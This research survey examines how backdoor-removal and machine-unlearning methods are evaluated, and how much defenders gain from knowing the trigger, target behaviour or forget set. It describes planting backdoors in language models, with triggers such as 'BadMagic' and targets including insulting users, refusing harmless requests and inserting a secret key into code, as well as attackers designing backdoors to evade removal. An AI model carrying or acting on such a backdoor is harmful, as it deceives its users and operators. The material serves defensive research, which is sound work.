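Backdoor removal methods have settings such as how long to retrain the model and how many of its internal units to delete. In a "supervised" defense, the designers tune these settings on models they know are poisoned, and keep the settings that best suppress the backdoor without harming the model's ordinary performance. A defender who suspects a model is poisoned cannot do the same, because they cannot measure the attack success rate without the trigger.

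The defender can plant backdoors in other models and tune the defense on those. This is legitimate, but it works only if the real backdoor behaves like the practice ones. *Universal Backdoor Attacks* (Schneider, Lukas and Kerschbaum, 2023) describes two backdoors that behave very differently. The researchers poisoned the training data of image classifiers so that an attacker could make the model assign an image to any of 1,000 classes by adding a small patch. In the simple version, each class had its own random patch. In the "universal" version, classes with similar features had similar patches, so learning one patch helped the model learn others.

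With 5,000 poisoned images, the simple attack succeeded 2.1% of the time and the universal attack 95.5%. The team had used early stopping, which ends training when the model stops improving or begins to memorise its training data. The model learned the simple backdoor only after about 70 passes through the data, when memorisation had begun, so early stopping usually prevented it. It learned the universal backdoor gradually, and stopping soon enough to prevent that would have made the model much less accurate on ordinary images. If a defender had tuned the stopping point on the simple backdoor, early stopping would have looked like an easy and effective defense, but it would have failed against the universal backdoor.

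The amount of poison also matters. With 8,000 poisoned images, the simple attack succeeded every time, despite early stopping. So a defender who guessed the right type of backdoor could still have tuned the defense on a version with too few poisoned images.

Backdoors in language models also vary. Raghuram, Kesidis and Miller (2024), in *A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models*, trained models to classify reviews as positive or negative, with a backdoor that made them call any review containing the phrase "tell me seriously" positive. The attack succeeded 99% of the time when the phrase was at the end of the reviews in both training and testing, and 64% of the time when its position was random in both. A defense that tries out suspicious phrases and raises an alarm if one of them changes at least 90% of negative verdicts would catch the first backdoor but miss the second.

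What holds for image classifiers may not hold for language models either. In images, part of a trigger is often enough to set off the backdoor, so a defense can try to rebuild the trigger piece by piece. In the language model with the trigger phrase at the end, the word "seriously" alone set off the backdoor only 21% of the time. For comparison, the full phrase caused the same error 10% of the time in a model trained without poison. Raghuram and colleagues conclude that searching for a trigger one word at a time may be less effective in language models.

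### When the choice makes little difference

Oracle selection inflates a result only if the settings affect it and the defender's own rule would choose worse ones. One of TERM's settings determines how much of the prompt it uses as a baseline for measuring attention. Changing this from 2 to 256 tokens (words or parts of words) did not affect the results, so tuning it on the test attacks could not have improved them.

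Sometimes a selection rule available to a defender does as well as the oracle. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found that ordinary training on Office-Home, a dataset of everyday objects in four visual styles, reached 67.5% accuracy with training-domain validation and 67.1% with oracle selection.

*Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* reports similarly small differences. When the researchers could choose separate settings for each test domain, oracle selection added between 0.07 and 1.26 points in four groups of tests. When one choice had to serve three test domains, the gain fell by 35% to 79%, and the largest remaining gain was 0.72 points. The same restriction would suit jailbreak defenses, because a defender who does not know which attack is coming must use one layer and one threshold for every attack. But it cannot remove every leak because, as the paper warns, researchers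 may have used test results to narrow the range of settings before the formal search began.

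## Knowing the trigger or the target behaviour in backdoor removal

A backdoor's target behaviour is what the model does when the trigger appears. Someone who downloads a language model usually knows neither the trigger nor the target behaviour, and may not know whether the model has a backdoor. Researchers who test removal methods know both, because they planted the backdoor themselves. Of three methods from 2026, NEEDLE needs the trigger, the dummy-backdoor method needs only the target behaviour, and Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning is meant to need neither.

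### Removing a backdoor with a known trigger

NEEDLE, which Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026), in *Removing the Needle in the Haystack*, introduced, edits a model's weights without retraining it. The defender has the poisoned model but not the original model or the training data. The defender also knows the trigger and how the attacker inserts it, and can therefore add it to any prompt and observe the result. The method has four steps:

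1. Take 100 ordinary prompts, make a copy of each with the trigger, and record the model's internal activity while it answers all 200. In each layer, the difference between the two averages gives a "backdoor direction", after removal of any part that points the same way as ordinary activity.
2. Compare 100 harmful requests that the model refused with 100 that it answered, and find four directions associated with refusal.
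3. In layers 12 to 34, change the weights so that they no longer write anything along the backdoor direction, but leave what they write along the refusal directions unchanged.
4. After editing each layer, correct for any change in refusal activity that the earlier edits caused.

The refusal directions need this protection because they overlap with the backdoor direction. Suppose a layer's activity consists of two numbers, the refusal direction is (1, 0) and the backdoor direction is (0.6, 0.8). An output of (4, 2) has a refusal component of 4 and a backdoor component of 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 2 = 4. Subtracting the backdoor component directly leaves (1.6, −1.2), which cuts the refusal component to 1.6. NEEDLE moves the output only at right angles to the refusal direction, which gives (4, −3). The backdoor component is then 0.6 × 4 − 0.8 × 3 = 0, and the refusal component is still 4. In general:

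new W = W − u(bᵀW) ÷ ‖u‖²

Here W is a matrix of output weights, b is the backdoor direction, and u is the component of b orthogonal to all four refusal directions. In one test on Gemma-3-4B, direct subtraction raised the share of harmful requests the model answered harmfully by 14.0 percentage points, compared with 5.8 for NEEDLE.

Kim and colleagues planted six backdoors, one at a time, in Gemma-3-4B and Qwen3-4B. The target behaviours were insulting the user, refusing harmless requests and inserting a secret key into code. The trigger was either the word "BadMagic" or a line at the start of the prompt giving the current year. NEEDLE lowered the average attack success rate from 99.5% to 1.7% on Gemma and from 99.1% to 5.0% on Qwen, and the models lost less than 1% of their performance on general tests.

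Comparing two of the methods gives an estimate of how much knowing the trigger helps the defender. Both fine-tune the model on the same 100 harmless prompts, with the same normal answers and settings, but one adds the trigger to every prompt. The table shows attack success rates in percent, averaged over both models and both triggers.

| Target behaviour | No defense | Fine-tuning without trigger | Fine-tuning with trigger | NEEDLE |
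|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insulting the user | 100.0 | 6.5 | 0.3 | 1.6 |
| Refusing harmless requests | 99.1 | 97.9 | 0.5 | 8.4 |
| Inserting a key into code | 98.8 | 97.6 | 87.8 | 0.0 |

Knowing the trigger improves fine-tuning by an average of 38 points across all the backdoors. This is the oracle gap for a defender who cannot find the trigger. The improvement is 97 points against the refusal backdoor, but only 10 against the code backdoor and 6 against the insult backdoor, which ordinary fine-tuning mostly removes even without the trigger.

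Fine-tuning probably helped little in the code tests because its prompts were general instructions, while that backdoor responds to the trigger only in coding requests. The model already answered most of the prompts normally, even with the trigger, so it had little to unlearn. NEEDLE estimated the backdoor direction from coding prompts, so it also used knowledge of which kind of request activates the backdoor. Kim and colleagues correctly describe the fine-tuning method as having the same trigger knowledge as NEEDLE, but its prompts were less suitable, which may explain part of the 88-point difference between the two methods. A defender with the trigger could discover the connection to code by trying the trigger on many kinds of requests.

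The refusal backdoor was the hardest for NEEDLE to remove. Its target behaviour is itself a refusal, so the method's first two steps find similar directions, one to delete and one to preserve. Kim and colleagues therefore changed the first step for this backdoor, placing the same normal answer after both versions of each prompt so that the step no longer compared refusing with answering. The right version of the method thus depends on the target behaviour, which anyone with the trigger can observe. Fine-tuning with the trigger removed the refusal backdoor more completely than NEEDLE did, but it raised the rate of harmful answers by 12 to 19 points, compared with 2 to 9 for NEEDLE.

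All these tests used the exact trigger. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that NEEDLE depends on how accurately an earlier step identified the trigger, and they point to programs that try to recover triggers from a poisoned model. The paper does not compare NEEDLE's results using the true trigger with its results using a recovered one, which would measure the oracle gap directly.

### Using a dummy backdoor with the same purpose

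The method in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* doesn't need the trigger. The defender plants a second backdoor with the same purpose as the suspected one, using a trigger of the defender's own choice, and then removes it. The hope is that the unknown backdoor will disappear with it. For a suspected jailbreak backdoor in a downloaded model, there are two rounds of fine-tuning:

1. Train the model to give harmful answers to 200 harmful requests that contain the word "BadMagic". At the same time, train it to refuse 200 harmful requests without that word, so that it does not lose its general tendency to refuse.
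2. Train it to refuse 200 harmful requests that contain "BadMagic".

The method is based on the finding that different triggers change a model's internal activity in similar directions. The researchers measured the average change that each trigger caused and compared these changes. In the middle and later layers, the cosine similarity was 0.8 to 1.0 for triggers of the same kind and 0.6 to 0.8 for triggers of different kinds, such as an inserted word and a Shakespearean writing style. Two backdoors with the same purpose may therefore share internal mechanisms even if their triggers are very different.

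The researchers tested the method on three models, each with three unknown triggers: a random string, Shakespearean style and a particular sentence structure. The attack success rate fell from 55–93% to 0–7%, and the two rounds took less than nine minutes on one graphics processor. Teaching the model to refuse harmful requests, without the dummy backdoor, was much less effective, leaving success rates of 24–88% on Llama-3.1-8B.

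To test how much it matters to know the unknown backdoor's purpose, the researchers also planted a dummy backdoor with a different purpose. The dummy made the model insult the user, while the unknown backdoor was for jailbreaking. The table shows the unknown backdoor's attack success rate, in percent, when its trigger was a random string.

| Model | Same purpose, before | Same purpose, after | Different purpose, before | Different purpose, after |
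|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 76.8 | 1.0 | 79.8 | 61.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 81.8 | 2.0 | 82.8 | 48.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 80.8 | 1.0 | 82.8 | 83.8 |

A correct guess about the purpose therefore does 46 to 83 points better than this wrong one. In practice, the gap depends on how well a defender can guess. Jailbreaking is an obvious candidate, but the paper notes that a language model's possible target behaviours are practically unlimited. It suggests, but does not test, planting several dummy backdoors with different purposes and removing them together, which might take longer and damage the model.

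The measure of success also somewhat favours this method. An attack counts as successful if the answer contains no standard refusal phrase, and the second round of training teaches the model to refuse, so a model that refused too much would look very safe. The paper does not report how often the model refuses benign requests, only a general helpfulness score out of 10. That score stayed about the same or rose for Llama and Qwen but fell for Mistral, from about 4.6 to between 4.0 and 4.2.

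### A method that claims to need neither

Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning (DeCNIP) comes from Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*. They assume that the defender has the model's weights but not its training data, the exact trigger or the method of attack. DeCNIP first searches for strings that work like a trigger, and then weakens the neurons that respond to them:

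1. Put a neutral string, "!!!", in front of 50 harmful requests.
2. Repeatedly replace parts of the string so that the model's output becomes more like its output for harmless requests.
3. Keep the resulting string if it gets harmful answers to a large enough share of the requests.
4. Find the neurons whose activity is very different when the string is present.
5. Multiply the weights of those neurons by a damping factor between 0 and 1.

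The search produced mostly gibberish that didn't resemble the real triggers. Yet weakening about 0.1% of the neurons also cut the real triggers' average success rate from 65.2% to 2.5% across five models and four attacks. The best of seven other defenses left it at 22.6%.

But the method as tested does use the trigger. Li and colleagues set the threshold in step 3 at 90% of the original trigger's attack success rate, which only someone who has that trigger can calculate. A fixed threshold would be hard to choose, because the original triggers' success rates ranged from 21% to 88%. A threshold of 60%, for example, would probably have rejected every string found for Gemma-2-9B, since the best of them succeeded 57% of the time on the test requests.

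With a low threshold, some of the strings that pass may be ordinary jailbreaks, because the search is modelled on GCG, which finds strings that jailbreak models without any backdoor. A defender could run the search on a clean model to learn what success rate to expect, but the paper reports no such control, so it is unclear whether DeCNIP can tell a poisoned model from a clean one. Weakening the neurons may still be useful if it blocks both real triggers and ordinary jailbreaks.

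The damping factor raises a milder concern because Li and colleagues chose its value, 0.1, by comparing six values on the same two sets of harmful requests they used for their main results. (Their list of settings gives 0.01, but the main results match those for 0.1.) The table shows how much the choice matters for two models under one of the attacks. The coding score is the percentage of programming problems solved on the first attempt.

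| Damping factor | Llama-3.1-8B, attack success | Llama-3.1-8B, coding | Qwen3-8B, attack success | Qwen3-8B, coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.3 | 4.5 | 2.4 | 1.3 |
| 0.1 | 1.0 | 47.9 | 4.7 | 79.3 |
| 0.25 | 1.8 | 48.5 | 41.7 | 79.5 |
| 1 (no change) | 86.5 | 48.9 | 78.5 | 81.0 |

The coding scores are enough to reject 0.01, which ruins both models, but not to choose between 0.1 and 0.25. On Qwen3-8B, that choice changes the attack success rate by 37 points. A defender can make it without the real trigger. The attack success rates for the damped models match the paper's results for the strings that DeCNIP found, so a defender could run the same comparison with those strings and a separate set of harmful requests. Two other settings, which determine how unusual a neuron must be before DeCNIP weakens it, also require no knowledge of the attack. Li and colleagues adjusted them for each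 model to keep the share of weakened neurons reasonable.

DeCNIP also assumes a target behaviour. It searches for strings that produce harmful answers to harmful requests, which suits it to jailbreak backdoors, the only kind tested. The search does not target triggers that make the model insult users or insert a key into code. The 50 requests used in the search came from JailbreakBench, a public collection that Li and colleagues had also used to plant at least two of the four backdoors. A real defender would not know which requests the attacker had used. A test whose organisers keep the trigger hidden, as some competitions do, would provide stronger evidence.

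### Removing unknown backdoors along with a known one

A defender who knows one trigger may be able to remove others without finding them. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (Bouger, Lasnier et al., 2026) tested this by planting eight backdoors together in each of several Llama and Qwen models. The backdoors came in four pairs, which made the model switch to French or German, write something positive or negative, say its name was Bob or Alice, or write only in capitals or only in lower case. Each trigger was three unusual words, such as "Jugaad Utepils Sisu".

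The team then trained separate copies of each model, each to ignore a single trigger. They inserted the trigger into 1% of the training texts and left the rest of each text unchanged, so the model learned to continue normally after it. This took only 20 training steps. A control copy, trained on similar texts with no triggers, kept its backdoors, so further training alone does not explain the results.

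In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the German backdoor or either letter-case backdoor also disabled the French one, but removing the Bob backdoor hardly affected it. The Bob and Alice backdoors were the most persistent in every model. They generally survived the removal of backdoors from other pairs, although removing Bob or Alice weakened some of the others. Bouger and colleagues suggest that a fixed sentence may depend on a broader or more robust mechanism than a general behaviour such as switching languages.

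To explain which removals carry over, the team measured how much each component of the model changed during training:

shift = average distance between a component's activity before and after the removal

distance between two removals = sum, over all components, of |shift in the first − shift in the second|

The second quantity is the Cross Activation Shift Distance. To predict whether removing the German backdoor will also disable the French one, the team runs prompts with the French trigger and compares the activation shifts caused by each backdoor's removal. A small distance means the two removals changed the same components by similar amounts. The French backdoor tends to remain fully active until the distance falls below a certain level, then fails abruptly. In four Llama and Qwen models, the average rank correlation between distance and remaining attack success was 0.875 to 0.945, where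 1 would mean that the two always rise together.

This measure explains the results afterwards, but a defender cannot use it as a guide. Calculating it for a given backdoor requires the trigger and a copy of the model trained to ignore that trigger, and a defender who had both would not need the prediction.

The team also studied models with backdoors planted at different stages of training. The developers of Gaperon, a French-English model family, had planted French and German backdoors during the original training, and Bouger and colleagues added the other six afterwards. In the larger Gaperon model, removing either language backdoor also removed the other. Removing the lower-case backdoor, which was added later, weakened both language backdoors. This last result is the closest the study comes to its proposed defense, which is to plant a known backdoor in a suspect model and then remove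 it to disable any others.

In Bouger and colleagues' experiments, removal carried over between backdoors with quite different purposes, whereas in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* the method failed when the purposes differed. The form of the triggers may explain this. Bouger and colleagues acknowledge that because all their triggers were three rare words, the models may have partly learned to ignore phrases of that kind. If so, their defender benefits from knowing what an unknown trigger looks like. The dummy-backdoor method worked on triggers of very different forms, but only when the purpose matched. Perhaps removal works only if the known and unknown backdoors share either a purpose or a trigger form, but neither paper varied the two systematically.

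### Why every backdoor defense needs an assumption

It would be unreasonable to demand a backdoor defense that makes no assumptions. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj and colleagues (2023) argue that without some information about the structure of the training data, a backdoor is indistinguishable from a naturally occurring feature. Suppose a model writes hostile reviews whenever a prompt mentions a certain hotel. It may have learned this from genuine complaints or from fake ones that a competitor planted. If the text is the same in both cases, the resulting model is too, and examining the text or the model cannot reveal whether the complaints were genuine. Khaddaj and colleagues therefore explicitly assume that the backdoor is the strongest feature in the training data, and build a detection method on that assumption.

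A defender can check a suspected trigger more easily than a suspected purpose. They can add the trigger to some prompts, see whether the model misbehaves, and repeat the test after the removal. A defender who suspects only a purpose can't run this test. If the model behaves normally on ordinary prompts after the dummy-backdoor method is applied, the method may have removed the unknown backdoor, it may have failed, or there may never have been a backdoor.

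An attacker can also try to violate a defense's assumptions. Abad and colleagues (2025), in *SoK: The Last Line of Defense*, reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defenses and found that 58% tested an adaptive attacker, who knows the defense and tries to design a backdoor that survives it. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* does not test one, but suggests that such an attacker might try a backdoor that changes the model's activity in a different direction from any likely dummy. Kim and colleagues also list attacks designed to evade their kind of removal as a limitation of their tests.

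Abad and colleagues also ran about 3,000 experiments of their own and found that the same defense could work well in one setup and poorly in another. They used default settings because they had no rule for choosing better ones. This avoids tuning a defense on backdoors whose triggers the tester knows, but it may understate what the defense could achieve with suitable settings. A defender without such a rule would be in the same position, so the default results may be more realistic.

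### When a defender has the trigger

In practice, defenders get trigger examples from incidents and red teaming. If a deployed model suddenly inserts a key into a program or insults a customer, the operator may have a record of the prompt that caused it. An audit of the training data may also find poisoned examples, though often only some of them.

Even then, the defender has only an example of the trigger at work, while NEEDLE needs the trigger itself and the rule for inserting it. If the trigger is a short phrase, the defender can delete words from the prompt until the behaviour stops, then try the remaining phrase in other prompts and positions. This is harder if the trigger is a writing style or sentence structure, because there is no phrase to isolate, or if the backdoor works only with certain requests, as in the code tests.

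Part of a trigger may be enough to confirm a suspected backdoor. Li and colleagues planted a backdoor with the trigger "BadMagic" in two models and tried fragments of the word on 50 harmful requests. In Llama-2-7B, the full word worked 70% of the time, "Magic" 36% and "gic" 32%. In Qwen2.5-7B, the figures were 50%, 18% and 6%. The fragments' actual effect may be smaller, because the paper gives no success rate for the same requests without any trigger. In the review classifier that Raghuram and colleagues studied, a single word from the trigger phrase was also much weaker than the whole phrase. A removal method that compares activity with and without the trigger would presumably get a weaker signal from a fragment, but none of these papers includes a test of this.

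Finding one trigger also does not show that it is the only one, since an attacker who can plant one backdoor can plant several. Experiments by Bouger and colleagues suggest that removing the known backdoor will disable some of the others but not all. The defender can confirm that the known trigger no longer works, but cannot test triggers that nobody has found.

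## Knowing exactly what must be forgotten

A defender could also try to remove a backdoor by unlearning the poisoned data that caused it, but would need to know which data was poisoned. Most unlearning methods start with a complete and correct forget set (the training examples to remove), and many also use the retain set (the rest of the training data). Researchers can always supply both because they decide what to remove, and a company deleting a customer's account often can too. But a company that finds tampered images in data from the web, or that has agreed to stop its model reciting a song, may know only some of the data responsible.

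### How benchmarks supply the forget set

Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *TOFU*, introduced what *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) calls the "de facto testbed" for unlearning in language models. A TOFU test has four steps:

1. GPT-4 invents 200 authors and writes 20 questions and answers about each.
2. Researchers fine-tune a model on all 4,000 question-answer pairs, until it can answer most of the questions.
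3. They give the unlearning method the pairs about 2, 10 or 20 of the authors as the forget set, and the other pairs as the retain set.
4. They compare the result with a model fine-tuned on the retain set alone.

Because the authors in TOFU are fictitious, the researchers know the only source of the model's knowledge about them. Maini and colleagues acknowledge that unlearning in practice requires finding a forget set and then removing its influence, and that TOFU tests only the removal. They also expect a suitable retain set to be hard to find, although the methods that used one in their tests did better than those that didn't.

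The simplification was reasonable, since none of the four methods TOFU tested unlearned effectively even with both sets. But a good TOFU score shows only that a method works when it is given exactly what to remove.

### Finding only some of the poisoned data

Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, tested what happens when developers have identified only part of the corrupted data. They corrupted the training data of image classifiers in two ways. In the poisoning test, they added a small white patch to 1% of the images and gave them all the same label, so the patch became a backdoor trigger. In the label-confusion test, they picked two similar classes, such as cats and dogs, and swapped the labels on half the images in each. They then gave each unlearning method between 10% and 100% of the corrupted images to unlearn.

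Even full retraining did not remove the backdoor when the developers had found only 80% of the poisoned images. In the tests with 500 poisoned images, the remaining 100, about 0.2% of the training data, were enough to plant it again.

Suppose that 1,000 of 100,000 training items are poisoned, and the developers have identified 30% of them. Deleting those 300 lowers the poisoned share of the data only from 1% to 0.7%, and the retrained model learns the backdoor again from the other 700. If 200 poisoned items are enough to plant the backdoor, the developers must find more than 800 before retraining helps. A method that imitates retraining perfectly with less compute would reproduce the backdoor too.

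Missing some of the corrupted images mattered less for label confusion than for backdoors. Retraining corrected more of the errors as the developers identified more of the mislabeled images, presumably because each one does a little harm, whereas a few poisoned images can keep a backdoor working.

One method, Selective Synaptic Dampening, removed the backdoor with only 10% of the poisoned images identified. It shrinks the parameters that matter much more to the forget set than to the retain set. Removing the backdoor this way lowered accuracy on other images by about 9 percentage points on one dataset and 3 on another, and the method did nothing against label confusion. Goel and colleagues found a likely reason when they divided each parameter's importance for the forget set by its importance for the retain set. For the backdoor, a few parameters had ratios as high as about 800, while for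 label confusion none reached 200. A backdoor that depends on a few parameters is easier to remove without finding all the data that created it.

The test still helps the developers somewhat, because the identified images are a random sample of the corrupted ones and include no clean images. Developers could get a random sample by carefully inspecting a random part of the training data, but an automatic detector might find mainly the obvious cases and also flag some clean images.

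Goel and colleagues did avoid oracle selection. They chose each method's settings by its accuracy on ordinary validation images and by how many of the identified images changed class. Developers can measure both without knowing the trigger or the identified images' correct labels.

### Requests that do not match what the model knows

People who ask a company to remove their personal information from a language model cannot see what the model has memorised, so they may leave out facts it knows and include facts it never learned. In *Confess What You Know*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested both errors on 20 of TOFU's fictional authors. They trained a model on ten facts about each author and then unlearned only five of those facts. In another test, the request also included five facts per author that the model had never encountered.

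The unlearning method was gradient ascent, which reverses ordinary training on the forget set. The table shows the average probability, in percent, that the model assigned to the correct answers before and after 60 steps.

| Facts tested | Before | After an incomplete request | After adding unknown facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known and requested | 99.5 | 31.2 | 29.2 |
| Known but not requested | 99.6 | 62.4 | 38.2 |
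| About other authors | 99.5 | 65.8 | 41.2 |

When the request covered only five of the ten facts about a person, the model's knowledge of the other five declined only slightly more than its knowledge of unrelated authors, so almost all of that decline was general damage to the model. Adding unknown facts to the request barely improved the intended forgetting but did far more damage elsewhere.

Kim and colleagues explain this with gradients. The gradient for a set of examples shows how a small change to each parameter would affect the model's loss, or error, on those examples. For one small step of gradient ascent:

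change in loss on data D ≈ η × (g_F · g_D)

Here η is the step size, g_F is the gradient for the forget set and g_D is the gradient for D. If the two gradients point in unrelated directions, their dot product is near zero and the step barely affects D. The gradient for other authors overlapped little with the gradient for the known facts but strongly with the gradient for the unknown facts. The model had no specific memory of the unknown facts to erase, so the step seems to have suppressed its answers to such questions in general. A method that also trains on the retain set might do less damage, since gradient ascent alone does nothing to protect other knowledge.

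The paper's proposed solution, CONFS, has the model produce its own forget set:

1. Give the model only the person's name and ask what it knows, five times.
2. Use GPT-4o to split the answers into single facts.
3. Ask the model for related details, such as the publication year of a book it mentioned.
4. Turn the facts into questions and answers, and discard those that the model does not reproduce consistently.

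Kim and colleagues compared this surrogate set with TOFU's true forget set. The table shows the probability of correct answers after unlearning, in percent, which should be low for the target authors and high for the others. Gradient difference adds ordinary training on the retain set to gradient ascent, and negative preference optimization is a gentler form of gradient ascent.

| Unlearning method | True set, targets | True set, others | CONFS, targets | CONFS, others |
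|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 30.3 | 33.1 | 37.2 | 62.1 |
| Gradient difference | 44.8 | 84.3 | 52.1 | 78.1 |
| Negative preference optimization | 31.8 | 35.3 | 44.3 | 68.1 |

The true set removed more of the target knowledge, by 7 to 13 points. But with two of the methods it also did much more damage, so these differences don't show the oracle gap at equal damage. With gradient difference, the true set removed more and did less damage. However, when the researchers measured how much of the correct answer appeared in the model's own answer, CONFS did better on both removal and damage. So it is unclear how much a defender loses by using CONFS instead of the true set.

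In a separate check, 54% of the facts in the surrogate set were not in the true set, compared with 68% and 91% for two simpler ways of asking the model. Kim and colleagues deliberately accept some of these extra facts because a falsehood that the model repeats consistently can also harm the person concerned. They limit the method to facts about people and other named entities, so it may not suit unlearning long passages or skills.

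*LLM Unlearning on Noisy Forget Sets* (2025) reports that hiding up to about 30% of the forget data had little effect on unlearning, but that test hid parts of each example, whereas Kim and colleagues omitted entire facts. An unlearning method may be able to locate the memory of a passage from the text that remains, but it apparently cannot locate one fact about a person from another.

### Searching for the data behind a song or book

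A songwriter who asks for a song to be forgotten names the song, not the training documents from which the model learned its lyrics. Jha, Allouah and colleagues (2026), in *What to Forget in Unlearning?*, found matches for "Never Gonna Give You Up" in at least 147 documents in one training corpus. Lines from the song also appeared online in a program file and a food review. Part of a song's lyrics can even be in the training data before the song exists, as with one by The Weeknd that quotes a poem from 1910.

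The team tried to make models forget 50 songs or books at a time. They built forget sets by searching training corpora in three ways, and compared these with a forget set made of the exact passages used in the evaluation. A passage counted as extractable if the model, given 100 characters, assigned at least a 0.1% probability to the exact next 100. The table shows the percentage reduction in extractable passages for three unlearning algorithms, averaged over three models. "Other" means works the model should still be able to reproduce, so a lower number is better.

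| Source of forget set | SimNPO, requested | SimNPO, other | UNDIAL, requested | UNDIAL, other | RMU, requested | RMU, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword search, pretraining data | 10.5 | 18.7 | 98.2 | 83.5 | 32.8 | 35.5 |
| Keyword search, later training data | 6.8 | 20.1 | 92.9 | 86.5 | 37.4 | 48.2 |
| Exact-match search, later training data | 7.9 | 20.6 | 84.5 | 79.0 | 34.8 | 44.3 |
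| Evaluation passages | 100.0 | 84.9 | 100.0 | 84.1 | 67.5 | 66.1 |

With SimNPO, suppression across all six models in the study was about 21% using the searched sets and 99% using the evaluation passages. With UNDIAL, the searched sets worked nearly as well as the evaluation passages. The value of knowing the exact text therefore depends on the algorithm, and testing only SimNPO or only UNDIAL would give a misleading estimate. No combination of algorithm and text was selective, because whenever an algorithm suppressed most of the requested works, it also suppressed most of the others.

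Jha and colleagues describe the evaluation passages as a stress test, not a practical option. A publisher could supply the full text of a book, so the text is sometimes available. Scoring a method on the same passages it trained on is less realistic. The forget sets also differed in size, which changed the amount of training, so the content of the passages may not explain the whole difference.

### Unlearning without the forget set

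Some methods need less data. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* points out that companies often collect deletion requests and process them in batches, so they may keep the data for months after someone asks them to delete it. The paper's method, RELOAD, lets them delete it at once. At the end of training, the company saves the gradient for the whole dataset. Because the total loss is a sum over the training examples, subtraction later recovers the missing part:

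gradient for forgotten data = saved gradient for all data − gradient for retained data

RELOAD subtracts the retained data's gradient from the saved gradient to find the forgotten data's gradient. If the saved gradient for one parameter is 5 and the retained data account for 3, the forgotten data account for 2. RELOAD then takes one step that increases the loss on the forgotten data, resets the parameters most closely tied to those data, and fine-tunes the model on the retained data.

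Access to the forget set does not guarantee a better result. When RELOAD unlearned a random 10% of the training images in one dataset, the resulting model's accuracy on those images was within 0.3 points of a retrained model's. Four methods that had access to the forgotten images were 13 to 74 points off.

RELOAD has other drawbacks. The saved gradient has one number for every parameter, so it takes considerable space to store, and the company must save it before deleting any data. The gradient also describes the model only as it was at the end of training, which is why RELOAD can take just one step with it. On TOFU, RELOAD made the model forget two authors without harming its general performance, but when the model had to forget 10 or 20, its general performance did not recover. The paper suggests this is because RELOAD was limited to at most 195 retained examples.

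The company must also identify the right records, because the subtraction treats any copy left in the retain set as data to keep. But RELOAD can tolerate some omissions. In a test with 100 poisoned images, it largely corrected the model's errors even when the developers had identified only ten of the images.

*Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, 2025) instead removes the need for the retain set. Its method fine-tunes an image classifier on copies of the images to be forgotten, altered slightly so that the classifier gets them wrong. This lowers the classifier's confidence on the originals with little effect on its general accuracy.

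### Forgetting the examples but not the subject

A model can forget every example in the forget set and still know the subject. If a model must forget the Tokyo Tower, it should fail to recognise new photographs of the tower as well as those used for unlearning. In *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?*, Chew, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared eight earlier benchmarks for models that accept images and text. Five tested forgetting and retention on the same examples used for unlearning, and the other three only partly separated the test examples from the unlearning examples.

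The GEMMU benchmark covers 139 real people, landmarks, car brands and fruits, with five unlearning examples for every ten test examples. After unlearning, models often still recognised the subject in new images, so scores on the examples used for unlearning overstated the forgetting. The gap between the two sets was much smaller for questions that named the subject in text.

Forgetting can also be limited to one kind of input. The unlearning algorithm RMU reduced Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy on multiple-choice questions with pictures of the forgotten subjects from 88.8% to 2.5%, but reduced its accuracy on text questions about the same subjects only from 86.3% to 83.9%. The model still had the knowledge but could no longer connect the pictures to it.

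GEMMU also casts doubt on training facts into a model just before removing them, as TOFU and six of the eight earlier benchmarks do. Chew and colleagues compared real faces and landmarks with invented ones that they had added by fine-tuning. With one common algorithm, knowledge of the invented ones collapsed after a single pass through the data, while knowledge of the real ones faded much more slowly. Recently added facts may be less connected to the rest of the model's knowledge. They can also be removed perfectly by going back to the model as it was before fine-tuning, but developers have no such earlier version for facts learned in the original training.

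### When the forget set really is known

For some legal deletion requests, a complete forget set is a fair assumption. If a customer closes an account and asks the company to delete their data, the company can look up the records. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, argue that "machine unlearning" should refer only to this kind of task, where the forget set is precisely specified and the aim is to match a model retrained without it. They would use other names, such as suppression, editing or alignment, for refusing harmful requests, removing knowledge of a person or filtering prompts.

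Their main reason is that someone has to decide what these other requests cover. A request to forget Stephen King could refer to facts about his life, his books, quotations from them or film adaptations, and nothing in the training data determines which. They also object to papers that claim data deletion but test only whether the model stops answering certain questions, since a model can refuse to answer and still have the knowledge.

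Under this definition, a model may still answer a question about deleted data if the same information appears in a source it is allowed to keep. A method could also meet the definition by removing the influence of the 300 identified items in the earlier example, even though the backdoor would survive. That is acceptable for privacy, because the people behind the other 700 records may never have asked for deletion, but it is useless for repairing a poisoned model. Goel and colleagues similarly regard the difficulty of privacy deletion as mainly the amount of computation required, whereas repair also requires working out from a sample what the undiscovered corrupted data have in common.

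Other researchers might prefer to keep "unlearning" as a general term and qualify it, as in "data unlearning" and "behavior unlearning". Yoon and colleagues think this compromise is reasonable if each term has a suitable test.

Even a legal request does not always come with a complete forget set. Maini and colleagues designed TOFU around the case of a private individual who appears in a single Wikipedia article. If other websites have copied the article, the company also has to find those copies in its training data, and the person making the request may not know they exist.

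## Choosing and grading unlearning with a retrained model

Even with a complete forget set, a defender must decide how far the unlearning should go and then check the result. The standard for both is the retrained reference, a model trained without the forget set, because it cannot have learned from data it never saw. Training involves random choices, such as the order of the examples, so there is no single correct reference. *On the Limits of Observability for Evaluating Coverage in Machine Unlearning* (Luo, Yin and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines exact unlearning as matching the whole distribution of models that training without the forget set could produce.

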